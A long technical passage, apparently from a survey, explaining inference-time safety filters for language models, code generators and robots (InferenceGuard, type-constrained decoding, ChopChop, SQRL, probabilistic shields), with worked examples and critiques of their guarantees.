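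InferenceGuard could close the gap by returning a fixed refusal, which the cost model has already scored as within budget, whenever its best finished response is over budget. Every answer would then be within budget according to the cost model, but the program would lose some helpfulness on prompts where the search fails.

### Experiments

Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF with two models, Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which does. They counted a response as safe if its total cost was at most 10. In a comment posted with *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* on the Hugging Face website, the researchers note that a model can easily be safe by not answering, so they also measured helpfulness with a reward model. These are some of the results for Alpaca:

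| Method | Safe | Helpfulness score | Average cost | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.33 | 1.1 |
| Best of 500, fixed λ = 5 | 52.2% | 6.04 | −1.27 | 145 |
| Best of 500, budget tracking | 65.7% | 7.78 | 0.42 | 145 |
| Beam search, budget tracking | 58.9% | 8.29 | 0.64 | 39 |
| ARGS with the cost model | 81.6% | 0.19 | −2.21 | 78 |
| InferenceGuard, no critic | 88.1% | 7.08 | −0.63 | 65 |
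| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | −1.01 | 71 |

InferenceGuard has the highest safety rate, and its responses are more helpful than the base model's. But about one response in eleven is still over budget, so the program doesn't achieve the theorem's probability of one.

The two best-of-500 rows show the difference between limiting an average and limiting each response. With a fixed λ, the average cost is much lower than with budget tracking, yet more responses exceed the budget.

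Budget tracking picks a response that stays within the safety budget if any of the 500 do. It failed on 34% of prompts, so the base model presumably produced no such response to them in 500 attempts. This would practically never happen if every attempt had a 29.5% chance of being safe, whatever the prompt. The risk must be concentrated in certain prompts, on which the base model almost never stays within the budget.

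The retry seems to matter more than the critic. Beam search with budget tracking also uses 128 beams, and Ji and colleagues attribute its lower safety rate to being "blind to its previous mistakes". If the retry is the only difference, it raises the rate by 29 percentage points, and the critic adds three more. The program must then have run out of safe beams on at least 29% of prompts. In that case, the situation the theorem leaves out is common for Alpaca, and most of the improvement over ordinary beam search comes from a heuristic for handling it.

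With Beaver, the base model's responses were safe 75.9% of the time. InferenceGuard raised this to 99.7% without the critic and 100% with it, and the helpfulness score rose from 5.83 to about 10.3. Ordinary beam search with budget tracking did nearly as well, with 97.4% of responses safe and a helpfulness score of 10.31. Each of these methods took 39 seconds per response, while the base model took 1.2. The equal times suggest that retries were rare.

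A perfect score can't confirm a probability of one. Even if the evaluation covered all 3,400 test prompts, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.09%.

The same cost model guides the search and grades the results, so the safety rates may reflect its blind spots. Several averages in the table are below zero, so the model evidently gives some text negative costs, although the theory assumes that costs are never negative. Unless the program counts negative costs as zero, a response could exceed the budget, bring its total back down with harmless text and pass the final check.

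### Later work

The InferenceGuard paper, *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*, appeared in the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2026.

*Efficient Inference Scaling for Safety Assurance*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, casts some doubt on this kind of search. It reports that common search methods, which work well for reasoning, can do worse on safety than taking the best of N responses, because scoring partial responses so often takes a lot of computation. In the results for Alpaca, however, search did better. With roughly the same time, about a minute per response, InferenceGuard without the critic was safe 88% of the time, compared with 60% for the best of 200 with budget tracking. But the NeurIPS paper studies jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and Ji and colleagues leave those to future work.

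Researchers have also returned to the approach that Ji and colleagues rejected, which penalizes safety costs with a weight λ. Ji and colleagues objected that λ needs tuning, and in their experiments set it to 5 for nearly all the competing methods. Chittepu and colleagues instead calibrate λ to a budget for the average cost, so the poor results with a fixed λ are weak evidence about how well their method works.

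## Grammar and type filters for generated code

The filters described so far depend on trained classifiers and cost models because whether a response is harmful is a matter of judgment. Computer code, however, has formal rules that a program can check exactly. For example, a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run, either accepts a program or reports an error. Among working systems, filters that enforce such rules token by token therefore come closest to having exact values.

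Researchers call the method constrained decoding. At each step, the filter masks every token that would break the rule by setting its probability to zero, then rescales the remaining probabilities. It also masks the end-of-sequence token until the text is valid as it stands. The rule may be a grammar, which specifies where brackets, commas and keywords can go, or a type system, which tracks whether each value is a number, text or something else and forbids operations that don't fit a value's type.

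### No error so far, or still completable

A compiler can't serve as the filter because it checks whole programs, and almost every unfinished program is invalid. The filter needs a test that works on unfinished text. This could be an error check, which detects whether the text already contains a mistake, or a completability check, which determines whether at least one continuation would make the text a valid program.

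A partial program can pass an error check even when no continuation would make it valid. Suppose a program has declared the variables `count` and `total`, and the model writes `cot` where one of them must appear. An error check that applies only to finished names accepts `cot` because the name is unfinished. But no declared name begins with `cot`, so the check will reject every token that ends the name, and the model can only keep adding letters.

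A completability check rules out dead ends. If a prefix is completable, some valid program begins with it. If the prefix is already that whole program, the end-of-sequence token is admissible. Otherwise, the program's next token is admissible because it leads to another completable prefix, and the same argument applies to that longer prefix.

The argument holds only if the vocabulary can spell out any continuation. Mündler, He and colleagues note in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) that this is true in practice because vocabularies include all common single characters. The base model must also give the right token a positive probability, which top-k sampling may reduce to zero.

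Suppose the reward is 1 if the finished text is valid and 0 if it is not. If the base model gives every token a positive probability, it has some chance of writing any valid continuation, so every completable prefix has a value above 0. A prefix with no valid continuation has a value of 0. A completability filter is therefore a value filter that keeps every prefix with a value above 0. Since the size of the value doesn't matter, the filter can work without running the language model.

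### An example with four brackets

Suppose a text must consist of four brackets, each with a partner. Only "(())" and "()()" are valid. The base model writes an opening or a closing bracket with probability 0.5 each. An error check rejects any closing bracket that has no partner, and at the last token it rejects any text that leaves a bracket open.

| Text so far | Tokens left | Error so far | Completable in time | Value |
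|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(" | 3 | no | yes | 0.25 |
| "((" | 2 | no | yes | 0.25 |
| "()" | 2 | no | yes | 0.25 |
| "(((" | 1 | no | no | 0 |
| "(()" | 1 | no | yes | 0.5 |
| "())" | 1 | yes | no | 0 |

The error check allows "(((" because three opening brackets break no rule. A longer text could close them, as in "((()))", but here only one token remains. The model reaches this dead end a quarter of the time, and then neither bracket passes the check. A completability check rejects the third opening bracket, so the model closes the two it has opened.

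The number of tokens left therefore has to be part of the state, like the remaining safety budget in InferenceGuard. Many filters leave it out and check only whether a valid completion of *any* length exists, so they accept "(((". Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, report that, as far as they know, widely used tools such as Outlines and XGrammar all work this way. With such a filter, a model writing JSON, a common format for structured data, can keep opening braces until it hits the length limit.

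### Prefix automata

A completability check for brackets only needs to count them. Checking types is much harder, but it matters more. Mündler and colleagues found that when six open models wrote code in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, an average of 94% of the compilation errors were type errors and 6% were grammar errors.

Their filter uses an automaton, a device that reads text one character at a time and moves between states according to fixed rules. Some states are accepting, which means the text may end there. If the text is ambiguous, the automaton can be in several states at once.

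From every state a prefix automaton can enter, some further text leads to an accepting state, which isn't guaranteed in an ordinary automaton. This makes completability easy to check, because a prefix is completable exactly when the automaton is still in at least one state after reading it.

Mündler and colleagues build the automaton from small parts for names, numbers, expressions and statements. Joining two prefix automata in sequence gives another prefix automaton, as long as the second accepts at least one text. The states carry context, such as the names the program has declared, their types and the type the current function must return. Where the program needs a variable, the automaton follows only declared names, so `cot` would leave it in no state.

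A grammar fixed in advance can't keep track of names in this way. A grammar that accepts any name lets undefined ones through, and one with a fixed list blocks names the program has just declared. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments* that no finite set of precompiled grammars avoids both problems. When their grammar allowed any column name in database queries, all 90 queries in one test named a column that did not exist. They solve this by building the grammar during generation from the names available at that point.

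#### Can this expression still get the right type?

Unfinished expressions are the hardest part. In one example, the code ends with `parseInt(num`, but `parseInt` takes a string and `num` is a number. CodeLlama 34B, one of the six models, continued with `, 10)`, and the program did not compile. Continuing with `.toString()` could still have led to a valid program, because `num.toString()` is a string.

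The filter finds such continuations by searching a graph whose points are types and whose arrows are operations. An arrow for `.toString` leads from "number" to "function that returns a string", and an arrow for calling that function leads to "string". The search follows each path to its end before trying another, and marks the types it visits to avoid going in circles. If it finds a path to the required type, the automaton allows the first operation on that path. In the example, the filter rejects `, 10)` and CodeLlama writes `.toString()`.

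The graph can be infinite because every value in TypeScript has a member called `valueOf`, a function that returns the value, and that function has its own `valueOf`, and so on. Mündler and colleagues therefore stop the search from exploring types that seem much more complicated than it needs. This means the search can miss a path and reject a valid but unusual program, but it never reports a path that doesn't exist. They prove that the automaton keeps its defining property for the smaller set of programs it accepts, so the filter still has no dead ends.

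The automaton treats missing return values similarly. DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a function whose loop returns a divisor if it finds one, then tried to end the function after the loop. Because the loop might finish without finding a divisor, the filter required another statement, and the model added `return 1;`. A valid return statement is always available, because the program can return a fixed value of the required type.

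#### Fewer compilation errors, slightly more correct programs

The researchers tested the filter on TypeScript versions of two standard collections of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote programs from descriptions, the filter reduced compilation errors by an average of 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. A perfect grammar filter would have reduced them by only 9% and 5%.

The effect on correctness was smaller. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by a relative 3.5% for programs written from a description and 5% for translations from Python. Gemma 2 27B, for instance, went from 69.5% to 71.2% on HumanEval. Most programs compile without a filter, and a program that compiles can still compute the wrong thing. The gain was 37% for repairing programs that did not compile.

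These figures come from a favorable setup. The filter covers only part of TypeScript, so the researchers kept every program that compiled without it and used the filter only to rewrite the others. If the filter had always been on, it would have blocked some valid programs that use features it doesn't support.

The sampler draws one token at a time. If the filter rejects a token, the sampler sets that token's probability to zero and draws again. It continues until a token passes, whereas the value filter of Einbinder and colleagues gives up after K candidates. This is practical because rejections are rare. With Gemma 2 2B, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time. The median time per program rose by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP.

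CodeLlama still failed to produce a compiling program in 28 of its HumanEval attempts, down from 86, although an automaton with no dead ends should leave no compilation errors. Mündler and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to programs that did not finish within the token limit or the 300-second time limit. In one case, CodeLlama started to call `.sort` on a number, which has no such member. The filter steered it to `.toString`, and the model then kept adding calls without ending the expression, even though each prefix could have been completed into a program that compiles.

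### Sound checks and complete checks

Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ChopChop*, define completability for any rule about finished text. If Φ(x) means that text x obeys the rule, then

completable(s) = there is a text t such that Φ(s + t)

where t may be empty. They call a program that tests this a monitor. A monitor is sound if every prefix it accepts is completable, and complete if it accepts every completable prefix.

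An unsound monitor can let the model write a prefix that has no valid completion. A sound but incomplete monitor never does this, but it can still cause a dead end by accepting a prefix because it found a valid completion, then failing to find that completion one token later. A monitor that is both sound and complete avoids both problems. So does a prefix automaton, because its check is exact for the smaller set of programs it accepts.

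ChopChop works with syntax trees, which represent the structure of a program, instead of strings of characters. It builds a finite description of the trees for all possible completions of the current prefix, removes those that break the rule, and checks whether any are left. Suppose the task is to write a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and the text so far is `1+2`. ChopChop accepts this prefix because the 2 could be the start of 221, and 1 + 221 is a valid answer. It rejects `1+2+` because the second plus sign ends the number at 2, which is even.

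ChopChop also checks the finished text before returning it, so every program it returns obeys the rule, even if the monitor is unsound. However, an unsound monitor can prevent ChopChop from returning any program.

Nagy and colleagues point out that no type monitor can be both sound and complete for this problem. They chose completeness, so their monitor keeps every valid program but can let through prefixes that no valid program begins with. When the code calls a function, the monitor checks the argument types only once it knows which function is being called. Code is written from left to right, so the function's name usually comes before its arguments, and few of these invalid prefixes should get through.

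The type monitor was tested on 72 tasks at five sampling temperatures, for 360 runs per model. The table shows how many runs produced code that compiled.

| Filter | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | CodeLlama-7B | CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 214 | 308 | 259 |
| Grammar only | 126 | 289 | 236 |
| ChopChop with types | 274 | 339 | 319 |
| Mündler and colleagues | 337 | 351 | 347 |

The grammar filter did worse than no filter because its grammar covers only a small part of TypeScript and so blocked many programs that would have compiled. The filter by Mündler and colleagues covers more of the language, which is also why it did better than ChopChop.

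In a different test, the models had to rewrite a program in a small made-up language so that the new version was equivalent under a fixed list of algebraic rules. When the prompt simply asked for the program, none of the 50 runs per model succeeded without a filter, while 33, 43 and 42 succeeded with ChopChop. Because ChopChop's monitor is both sound and complete for this task, it can't have led the other runs into a dead end, so they must have run out of tokens or reached the time limit of 150 seconds.

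Output can also satisfy the grammar without solving the task. With only a grammar filter, CodeLlama-7B answered one of these tasks with an English sentence introducing the new program. The grammar accepted the sentence because a sequence of words parses as a function call in that language.

### Returning to an earlier prefix

If a filter reaches a dead end, the program can delete some tokens and try again. ChopChop's general algorithm keeps a list of prefixes and can return to any of them. In the bracket example, it could go back from "(((" to "((" and write a closing bracket instead.

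Going back one token at a time can be very slow if the mistake is far back. Suppose the text must be exactly 100 brackets long and the model starts with 51 opening ones. The 51st is the mistake, because only 49 tokens are left to close them. The error check finds nothing wrong until the final token, because even 49 closing brackets would leave two open, so no bracket is ever closed without a partner. The program would try all 2⁴⁹ endings, about 560 trillion, before it changed the 51st bracket. A completability check that takes account of the length would have rejected that bracket immediately.

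In their experiments, Nagy and colleagues undo only the token that the monitor has just rejected, which isn't enough if the model needs to change earlier code. In one program, CodeLlama-7B declared `divisors` as a constant and later tried to reduce it by one. The type filter would forbid the reduction, but the simplest fix is to change the declaration several lines above. Nagy and colleagues found that the model usually fails to recover from such conflicts. It may fill the remaining space with blank lines or comments, or write arithmetic so deeply nested that the monitor times out.

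### Fitting the ending into the length limit

For many formats, a filter can take the length limit into account at little cost. Asadulaev (2026), in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference*, computes in advance, for each state of the automaton, the fewest tokens needed to reach a valid ending. If d(s) is this number for prefix s and b tokens are left, the filter allows token a only if

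d(s + a) ≤ b − 1

After "((" in the bracket example, two tokens are left. The rule rejects a third opening bracket because it would leave one token to close three brackets. It accepts a closing bracket, which would leave one token for the one bracket still open.

The rule never leads to a dead end. If a valid ending fits in the remaining b tokens, the rule allows the first token of the shortest one, and the rest fits in the b − 1 tokens that are left. It is also the least restrictive rule that guarantees valid text. Any token it rejects leaves a prefix with no valid ending within the limit, so a filter that allowed such a token would sometimes fail.

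Asadulaev tested the rule with Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, on JSON records under tight length limits. All 90 outputs were valid with the rule, compared with 3 of 90 without it. For recursive formats, in which a record can contain other records of the same kind, the rule produced valid outputs under 54 of 61 limits, compared with 2 without it.

A valid output can still be nearly empty. One task was to extract the details of a conference. With a limit of 48 tokens, the output listed a single attendee named "Dr.". With a limit of 32, it left the venue and city blank and listed no attendees. A program could read either record without reporting an error, but someone relying on the second might wrongly conclude that nobody attended.

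Dang and colleagues enforce the limit similarly, by working backwards from the accepting states to find which states can still reach one in the remaining steps. In a test where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote JSON function calls within 128 tokens, all outputs were valid with their method, compared with about 95% with a mask that ignored the limit. Generation took 1.10 times as long with their method as without any filter, and 1.08 times as long with the other mask.

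### Keeping one completion in reserve

A table of shortest endings works if the automaton has a manageable number of states, but some formats have too many. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (Zhang, 2026) studies models that translate English sentences into formal descriptions of their meaning. In these descriptions, an entry such as "Patient +2" refers to a concept that appears two places later, so the description can't end until the model has supplied that concept. The length of the shortest ending depends on the combination of unresolved references.

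Zhang therefore doesn't compute the shortest ending. A simple procedure proposes some ending, for example by adding a placeholder for each missing concept, and the automaton checks that it is valid and fits into the remaining length. The decoder always keeps one such verified completion in reserve. At each step, it does the following:

1. It goes through the tokens that the model ranks above the next token of the reserve, starting with the highest.
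2. It takes the first of these for which it can find and verify a new completion that fits, and this completion becomes the new reserve.
3. If it finds none, it writes the next token of the reserve.

In the bracket example, the reserve after "((" is "))". If the model ranks a third opening bracket highest, the decoder searches for a completion, finds none that fits, and writes the first closing bracket of the reserve. The remaining closing bracket becomes the new reserve.

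If the decoder starts with a reserve, a stored completion that fits in the remaining length, it always has a token to write. Each step either replaces the reserve with another completion that fits or writes the reserve's next token. Writing that token shortens both the reserve and the remaining length by one, so the reserve still fits. The procedure that proposes completions doesn't have to find them all. If it misses one, the decoder may reject a usable token, but it still has its reserve. Some control-theoretic filters for robots similarly rely on a backup plan.

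To see how much the reserve matters, Zhang compared this decoder with one that searches for a new completion at every step and keeps none in reserve. The limit was 68 tokens, which is enough for about 90% of the correct descriptions. The decoder without a reserve failed on only one of 1,132 sentences. Zhang then made the search less reliable by randomly withholding some of the new completions.

| New completions withheld | Finished without a reserve | Finished with a reserve | Quality score with a reserve |
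|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,131 | 1,132 | 91.3 |
| 25% | 799 | 1,132 | 56.4 |
| 50% | 572 | 1,132 | 43.9 |
| 75% | 344 | 1,132 | 37.2 |

The failures without a reserve are dead ends of the kind an incomplete monitor can cause, since a valid completion existed but the search did not find it. With a reserve, every description was valid, but quality fell sharply as the decoder relied more on its placeholders. The quality score measures overlap with the correct description. When the search worked normally, the decoder overrode the model's first choice in only 316 of 50,442 decisions.

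Deleting tokens worked about as well here. Zhang also let the model write with a mask that ignored the limit, then cut each unfinished description back to the last point from which a valid ending fit within the limit. The quality score was again 91.3, but the program had to delete 567 tokens across 99 descriptions. It can't delete tokens that a user or another program has already acted on.

### Valid outputs with the wrong probabilities

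Like a value filter, a mask can guarantee valid output but still change how often the model gives each valid answer. The unbiased alternative is the base model conditioned on validity, which corresponds to the closest safe model described earlier.

Dang and colleagues show the difference with a model that writes three binary digits, each 0 or 1 with probability 0.5. Exactly one digit must be 1, so the valid texts are 001, 010 and 100. The base model writes these equally often, so conditioning on the rule should give each a probability of 1/3.

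| Text | Conditioned on validity | With a mask |
|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 010 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 100 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At the first digit, both 0 and 1 can be completed into a valid text, so the mask changes nothing and each keeps a probability of 0.5. After 0, two valid texts share that 0.5. After 1, the mask removes every continuation except 00, so 100 gets the full 0.5.

The mask does not account for how likely each digit is to lead to a valid text. The base model produces a valid text half the time after 0 and a quarter of the time after 1. Multiplying each digit's probability by this value gives 0.25 and 0.125, which rescale to 2/3 and 1/3. At the second digit after 0, both options have the same value, so the 2/3 splits evenly and each valid text gets the correct probability of 1/3.

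Making the mask account for the length limit doesn't remove this bias. All three texts in the example have the right length, and the mask already rejects every digit that would make a valid ending impossible. But it treats a value of 0.001 the same as a value of 0.9. This probably also contributes to the endless expressions in generated code, because the filter doesn't favor a branch that the model usually finishes over one that it almost never finishes.

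Dang and colleagues replace the language model's exact values with those of a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text trained to imitate the language model. They can calculate the simpler model's chance of a valid ending exactly, and use it to adjust the language model's probabilities. They also generate several responses in parallel, and at each step copy those that fit the target distribution well and drop others. With enough parallel responses, this corrects the remaining bias, even if the simpler model is a poor imitation.

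On the function-calling test, with 16 parallel responses, 71.6% of calls were correct with this method and 69.7% with an ordinary mask. The largest version of the simpler model made generation about ten times slower than it was without a filter. On a test with database queries, a single response was correct 56.2% of the time with the adjusted probabilities and 59.8% with the ordinary mask. With eight parallel responses, the adjusted method scored higher, at 69.1% compared with 67.2%.

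## Robot action filters: when chance chooses the next state

Filters for robot actions look much like filters for tokens, except that a robot's controller can't check the result of an action in advance. The same command may leave the robot upright on one attempt and on the floor on the next, whereas a grammar filter can check the exact text that results from each token. Some robot filters are several years older than the token filters. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) proposed an early one called SQRL, short for "safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning".

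### Masking risky actions

SQRL's training must start in a setting where failures do little harm, such as a simulator. There the controller learns an easier version of its task, while a neural network called the safety critic learns to predict failures such as falling over. The critic's output, Q(s, a), is the estimated risk of a later failure if the robot takes action a in state s and then continues with the filter on. Lower numbers are better, the reverse of a value estimate.

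When the robot moves on to a harder task, the filter masks every action whose estimated risk exceeds a limit ε:

π̄(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) if Q(s, a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

Here π is the controller's own distribution over actions and π̄ is the filtered one. The sign ∝ means the program rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. With ε = 0.1, the rule corresponds to a value threshold of 0.9.

The program draws several actions and picks among those that pass the filter. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. In the experiments, these fallback actions usually steadied the robot but limited what it could achieve in the rest of the episode.

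According to Lemma 1 of Srinivasan and colleagues, a controller that takes only actions that pass has a discounted probability of future failure of at most ε. The analysis makes four assumptions:

1. The critic is exact for every state and action the robot experiences.
2. If an action can lead directly to a failure, it does so with a probability above ε.
3. The training data cover every state and action that occurs in the new task.
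4. In every safe state, some action has a positive probability of leading to another safe state.

### What Assumption 4 leaves out

Assumption 4 does not ensure that the filter always leaves an action, because it requires only that some action may turn out well, while the filter requires one that is very likely to.

Suppose a delivery robot is standing on ice, where every action tips it over half the time and otherwise leaves it upright on the ice. With ε = 0.1, this satisfies Assumption 2, because 0.5 is above 0.1, and Assumption 4, because the robot may stay upright. The critic can be exact and the data complete. Every action still has a risk of at least 50%, so the filter rejects them all and the robot is at a dead end, even though all four assumptions hold.

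The proof in the appendix has the same gap. It uses the positive probability of reaching a safe state to conclude that the controller can always find a safe alternative. It ends with the statement that the method "works as long as there are safe actions", defined as actions that the controller might take and whose risk is below ε. The proof needs this condition, which is much stronger than Assumption 4 and amounts to the assumption of Einbinder and colleagues that the accepted mass is positive at every reachable prefix.

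With this stronger condition and no discount, the robot would never fail, which is better than Lemma 1 guarantees. An action that passes has a total risk of at most ε, so its risk of immediate failure is also at most ε, and by Assumption 2 that immediate risk must be zero. Similarly, a token filter with exact values never finishes an unsafe response. If a robot sometimes falls, at least one assumption must not hold for it.

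The discount causes a separate problem. By default, SQRL multiplies the weight of a failure by 0.7 for each step until it happens. Suppose the robot enters a corridor where, whatever it does, it has a 99% chance of falling seven steps later. At the entrance, the risk score is 0.99 × 0.7⁷, or about 0.08, and the filter allows the action. One step later, the score is about 0.12 for every action, and the filter rejects them all.

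This dead end can occur even when the critic has no error and nothing is random until the last step. Without a discount, the risk at the entrance would be 0.99, and the filter would have kept the robot out. The discount also lets through some actions that are immediately dangerous. For example, an action with a 12% chance of an immediate fall and no later danger scores only 0.7 × 0.12, or about 0.08.

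### Early results

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks. In the first, a point moved with noisy steps towards a goal behind two lava pits, and it fell in about 1% of the time during learning. In the second, a four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 meters per second had to learn to walk at 0.4. It fell around 5% of the time with SQRL, and about three times as often with the same learning algorithm without a critic. In the third, a robot hand had to rotate a cube. The hand dropped the cube less often with SQRL than with any other method, but it rotated the cube better with the algorithm without a critic.

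In the lava task, the point took the long way around both pits when the limit ε was 0.05 and went straight between them when it was 0.2.

The program also departed from the theory, in which the critic predicts what happens if the filter stays on. The program instead trained the critic on later actions drawn without the filter, because a critic trained as the theory prescribes was too pessimistic at first and rejected most of the safe actions.

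In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues deliberately trained a critic to overestimate risk. Their program draws up to 100 actions and, like SQRL, falls back on the least risky one. In simulations with vehicles, robot arms and a four-legged robot, it reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-learning methods.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues still saw failures when they set the permitted failure probability, χ, to zero. They attribute this mainly to the critic's errors early in training. The robot also has to fail a few times, because the critic can learn only from failures.

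Their formula for the filter's limit suggests that the fallback was busy in these runs:

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − failure rate in the previous round)

Here γ is the discount. If χ is zero, ε is at most zero, and it is negative after any round with a failure. If the critic outputs proper probabilities, a negative ε makes the filter reject every action, so the fallback makes every choice. The same happens at χ = 0.03 whenever more than 3% of the previous round's episodes ended in failure. Taking the least risky action is a sensible response to a bad round, but the threshold no longer indicates how safe that action is.

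The problem of random transitions doesn't depend on the size of the model. These results are now mainly of historical interest, though, since SQRL used networks with two hidden layers of 256 units each, while the newest filters steer large pretrained models.

### One action, several next states

In text, the current prefix and the chosen token fully determine the next prefix. A threshold on a token is therefore a threshold on the state that follows. For a robot, an action has several possible results, and its value is an average over them:

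Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

As in the earlier sections, Q and V are probabilities of a safe ending, and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads from state s to state s′. The average of V over the possible next states can be above the threshold even when V is far below it in some of them.

Suppose the delivery robot can take a shortcut past the ice. It arrives safely 95% of the time and slides onto the ice the other 5%. For simplicity, we give the ice a value of 0, since a robot with a 50% chance of falling at every step will almost certainly fall within ten steps. The value of the shortcut is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. The shortcut passes a threshold of 0.9, but one in 20 robots that take it ends up on the ice, where no action passes.

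The argument that ruled out dead ends after the first token fails here because it depends on the new *state* having a value of at least c. In this example, the *action* has a value of at least c, but the robot then has to act from the one state it reaches, which may be the bad one.

The bound for the whole run still holds at the start if the values are exact for the unfiltered controller and the fallback takes the action with the highest value. At every state, the filter or the fallback then chooses actions whose average value is at least that of the unfiltered controller's actions. The backwards proof of Theorem 3.2 therefore still works, with an extra average over the possible next states. If the first action passes a threshold of 0.9, at least 90% of runs end safely, so the chance of ever entering an unrecoverable state is at most 10%.

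The safety floor was supposed to hold at every state the robot can reach, but it fails on the ice, where the chance of a safe ending is zero. Although the 90% chance promised to the operator was correct at the start, it no longer applies once the robot has slipped.

### Thresholds that forget past risk

That bound depends on what future behavior the values assume. Many robot filters, called shields in this field, instead measure how safe the robot would be if it acted as cautiously as possible from the next step on. This keeps more actions available, but the risks can add up.

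Suppose the robot makes 20 deliveries, each by the shortcut or by a longer route with no risk. Taking the shortcut once and the long route on every later trip has a total risk of 5%, so a shield with a 10% limit allows the shortcut on the first trip. The shield makes the same calculation on each later trip and allows the shortcut again. A robot that takes every shortcut has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of ending up on the ice.

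In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use a shield of this type. It allows an action if the robot could then stay safe for a fixed number of steps with at least 95% probability. They point out that the shield doesn't account for past risk and that the robot may reach a state where no action qualifies. In that case, the shield allows every action within one percentage point of the safest.

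The shield doesn't need the transition probabilities in advance, because it estimates them as the robot learns. At first, almost every action looked unsafe, so a cautious version of the shield mostly used the fallback. In four of the five test environments, most versions rarely needed the fallback after one or two updates. In the fifth, where a simulated aircraft had to avoid another that changed altitude at random, the shield kept using the fallback, and about 8% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe.

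How far the shield looks ahead also matters. In an environment called "crossroads", the robot chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, then follows it for 100 steps. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead, 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as with no shield, but none were unsafe when it looked 100 steps ahead. In another environment, where the robot had to collect rewards close to a gravity well, looking 200 steps ahead instead of six reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but it also reduced the average reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

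*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) divides the total limit ε among the steps so that their combined risk stays within it, much as Anchored Decoding divides its budget among tokens. A backup policy trained only for safety takes over whenever an action's risk exceeds the limit for its step. For 20 deliveries and a total limit of 10%, an equal split allows 0.5% per trip. The robot could then never take the shortcut, although taking it once would be well within the total.

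### Sharing the remaining risk among the outcomes

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues make better use of the allowance. Their robot carries a "safety level", which is the highest probability of failure it may still have. Before acting, it assigns a new level to each state that the action might lead to. These levels must meet two conditions:

1. Their average, weighted by the probabilities of the states, is no higher than the current level.
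2. No state's level is below the smallest failure probability that is achievable from that state.

Suppose the delivery robot starts with a level of 10%. The shortcut has a 5% chance of putting it on the ice, where a fall is certain and the level must therefore be 100%. This uses up 0.05 × 100% = 5 percentage points. The other 5 points go to the 95% of cases in which the robot arrives safely, so its new level in those cases is 5/0.95, or about 5.3%. A second shortcut reduces the level to about 0.3%, which is too low for a third.

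| Rule for 20 deliveries | Shortcuts allowed | Chance of ending up on the ice |
|---|---|---|
| The same 10% limit on every trip | 20 | 64% |
| A total of 10%, split equally | 0 | 0% |
| Safety level shared among outcomes | 2 | 9.75% |

(The method also lets the robot choose at random between actions, so it could use up the last 0.3% by taking a third shortcut about one time in 18.)

This shield always leaves at least one action available, because the level is never below the smallest achievable risk and so always permits the safest action. On the ice the level is 100%, so the shield allows any action. This doesn't help the robot, but the initial calculation already includes this outcome. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the probability of failure over the whole run stays within the initial limit if some policy can meet that limit from the start.

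InferenceGuard's budget for text subtracts the cost of what the model has already written, whereas the safety level divides the risk that lies ahead among the possible next states. In text, each token leads to only one next state, so there would be nothing to divide.

The drawback is that the program needs the probability that each action leads to each state, at least where safety is concerned. *ProSh* (2025) doesn't need a known model, but its risk budgets are looser as a result, in that the average budget after a step only approximately equals the budget before it.

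### Agents built on language models

A language model that operates tools or a robot has the same problem, because its next state includes the world's response as well as its own text. Little research addresses this. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found only one study that treats the safety of such agents as a matter of probability.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a household agent that puts water on to boil and then leaves the kitchen to bring in a parcel for the user. The agent hasn't broken any rule yet, but the danger grows with every minute the stove is unattended. The paper's monitor simplifies each situation to a few facts, such as whether the stove is on and where the agent is. From records of earlier runs, it estimates how often each situation leads to each of the others. It then calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe, and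 intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

For household agents, unsafe behavior fell by 65% when the monitor prompted the agent again, and the agents completed 80% as many tasks as without the monitor. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behavior by 94%, but the agents completed fewer tasks than when they were prompted again. In driving simulations, the monitor warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds in advance at a threshold that caused no false alarms.

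ProbGuard checks the state the agent is already in, so it acts after a random transition instead of filtering each action beforehand. Wang and colleagues analyze how much data ProbGuard's model of the agent needs to be accurate, but an accurate warning doesn't ensure that a safe action is still available.

### The future an action leaves open

*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent treatment of this problem. It studies vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. Its method leaves the model unchanged and changes only how an action is chosen from those the model proposes.

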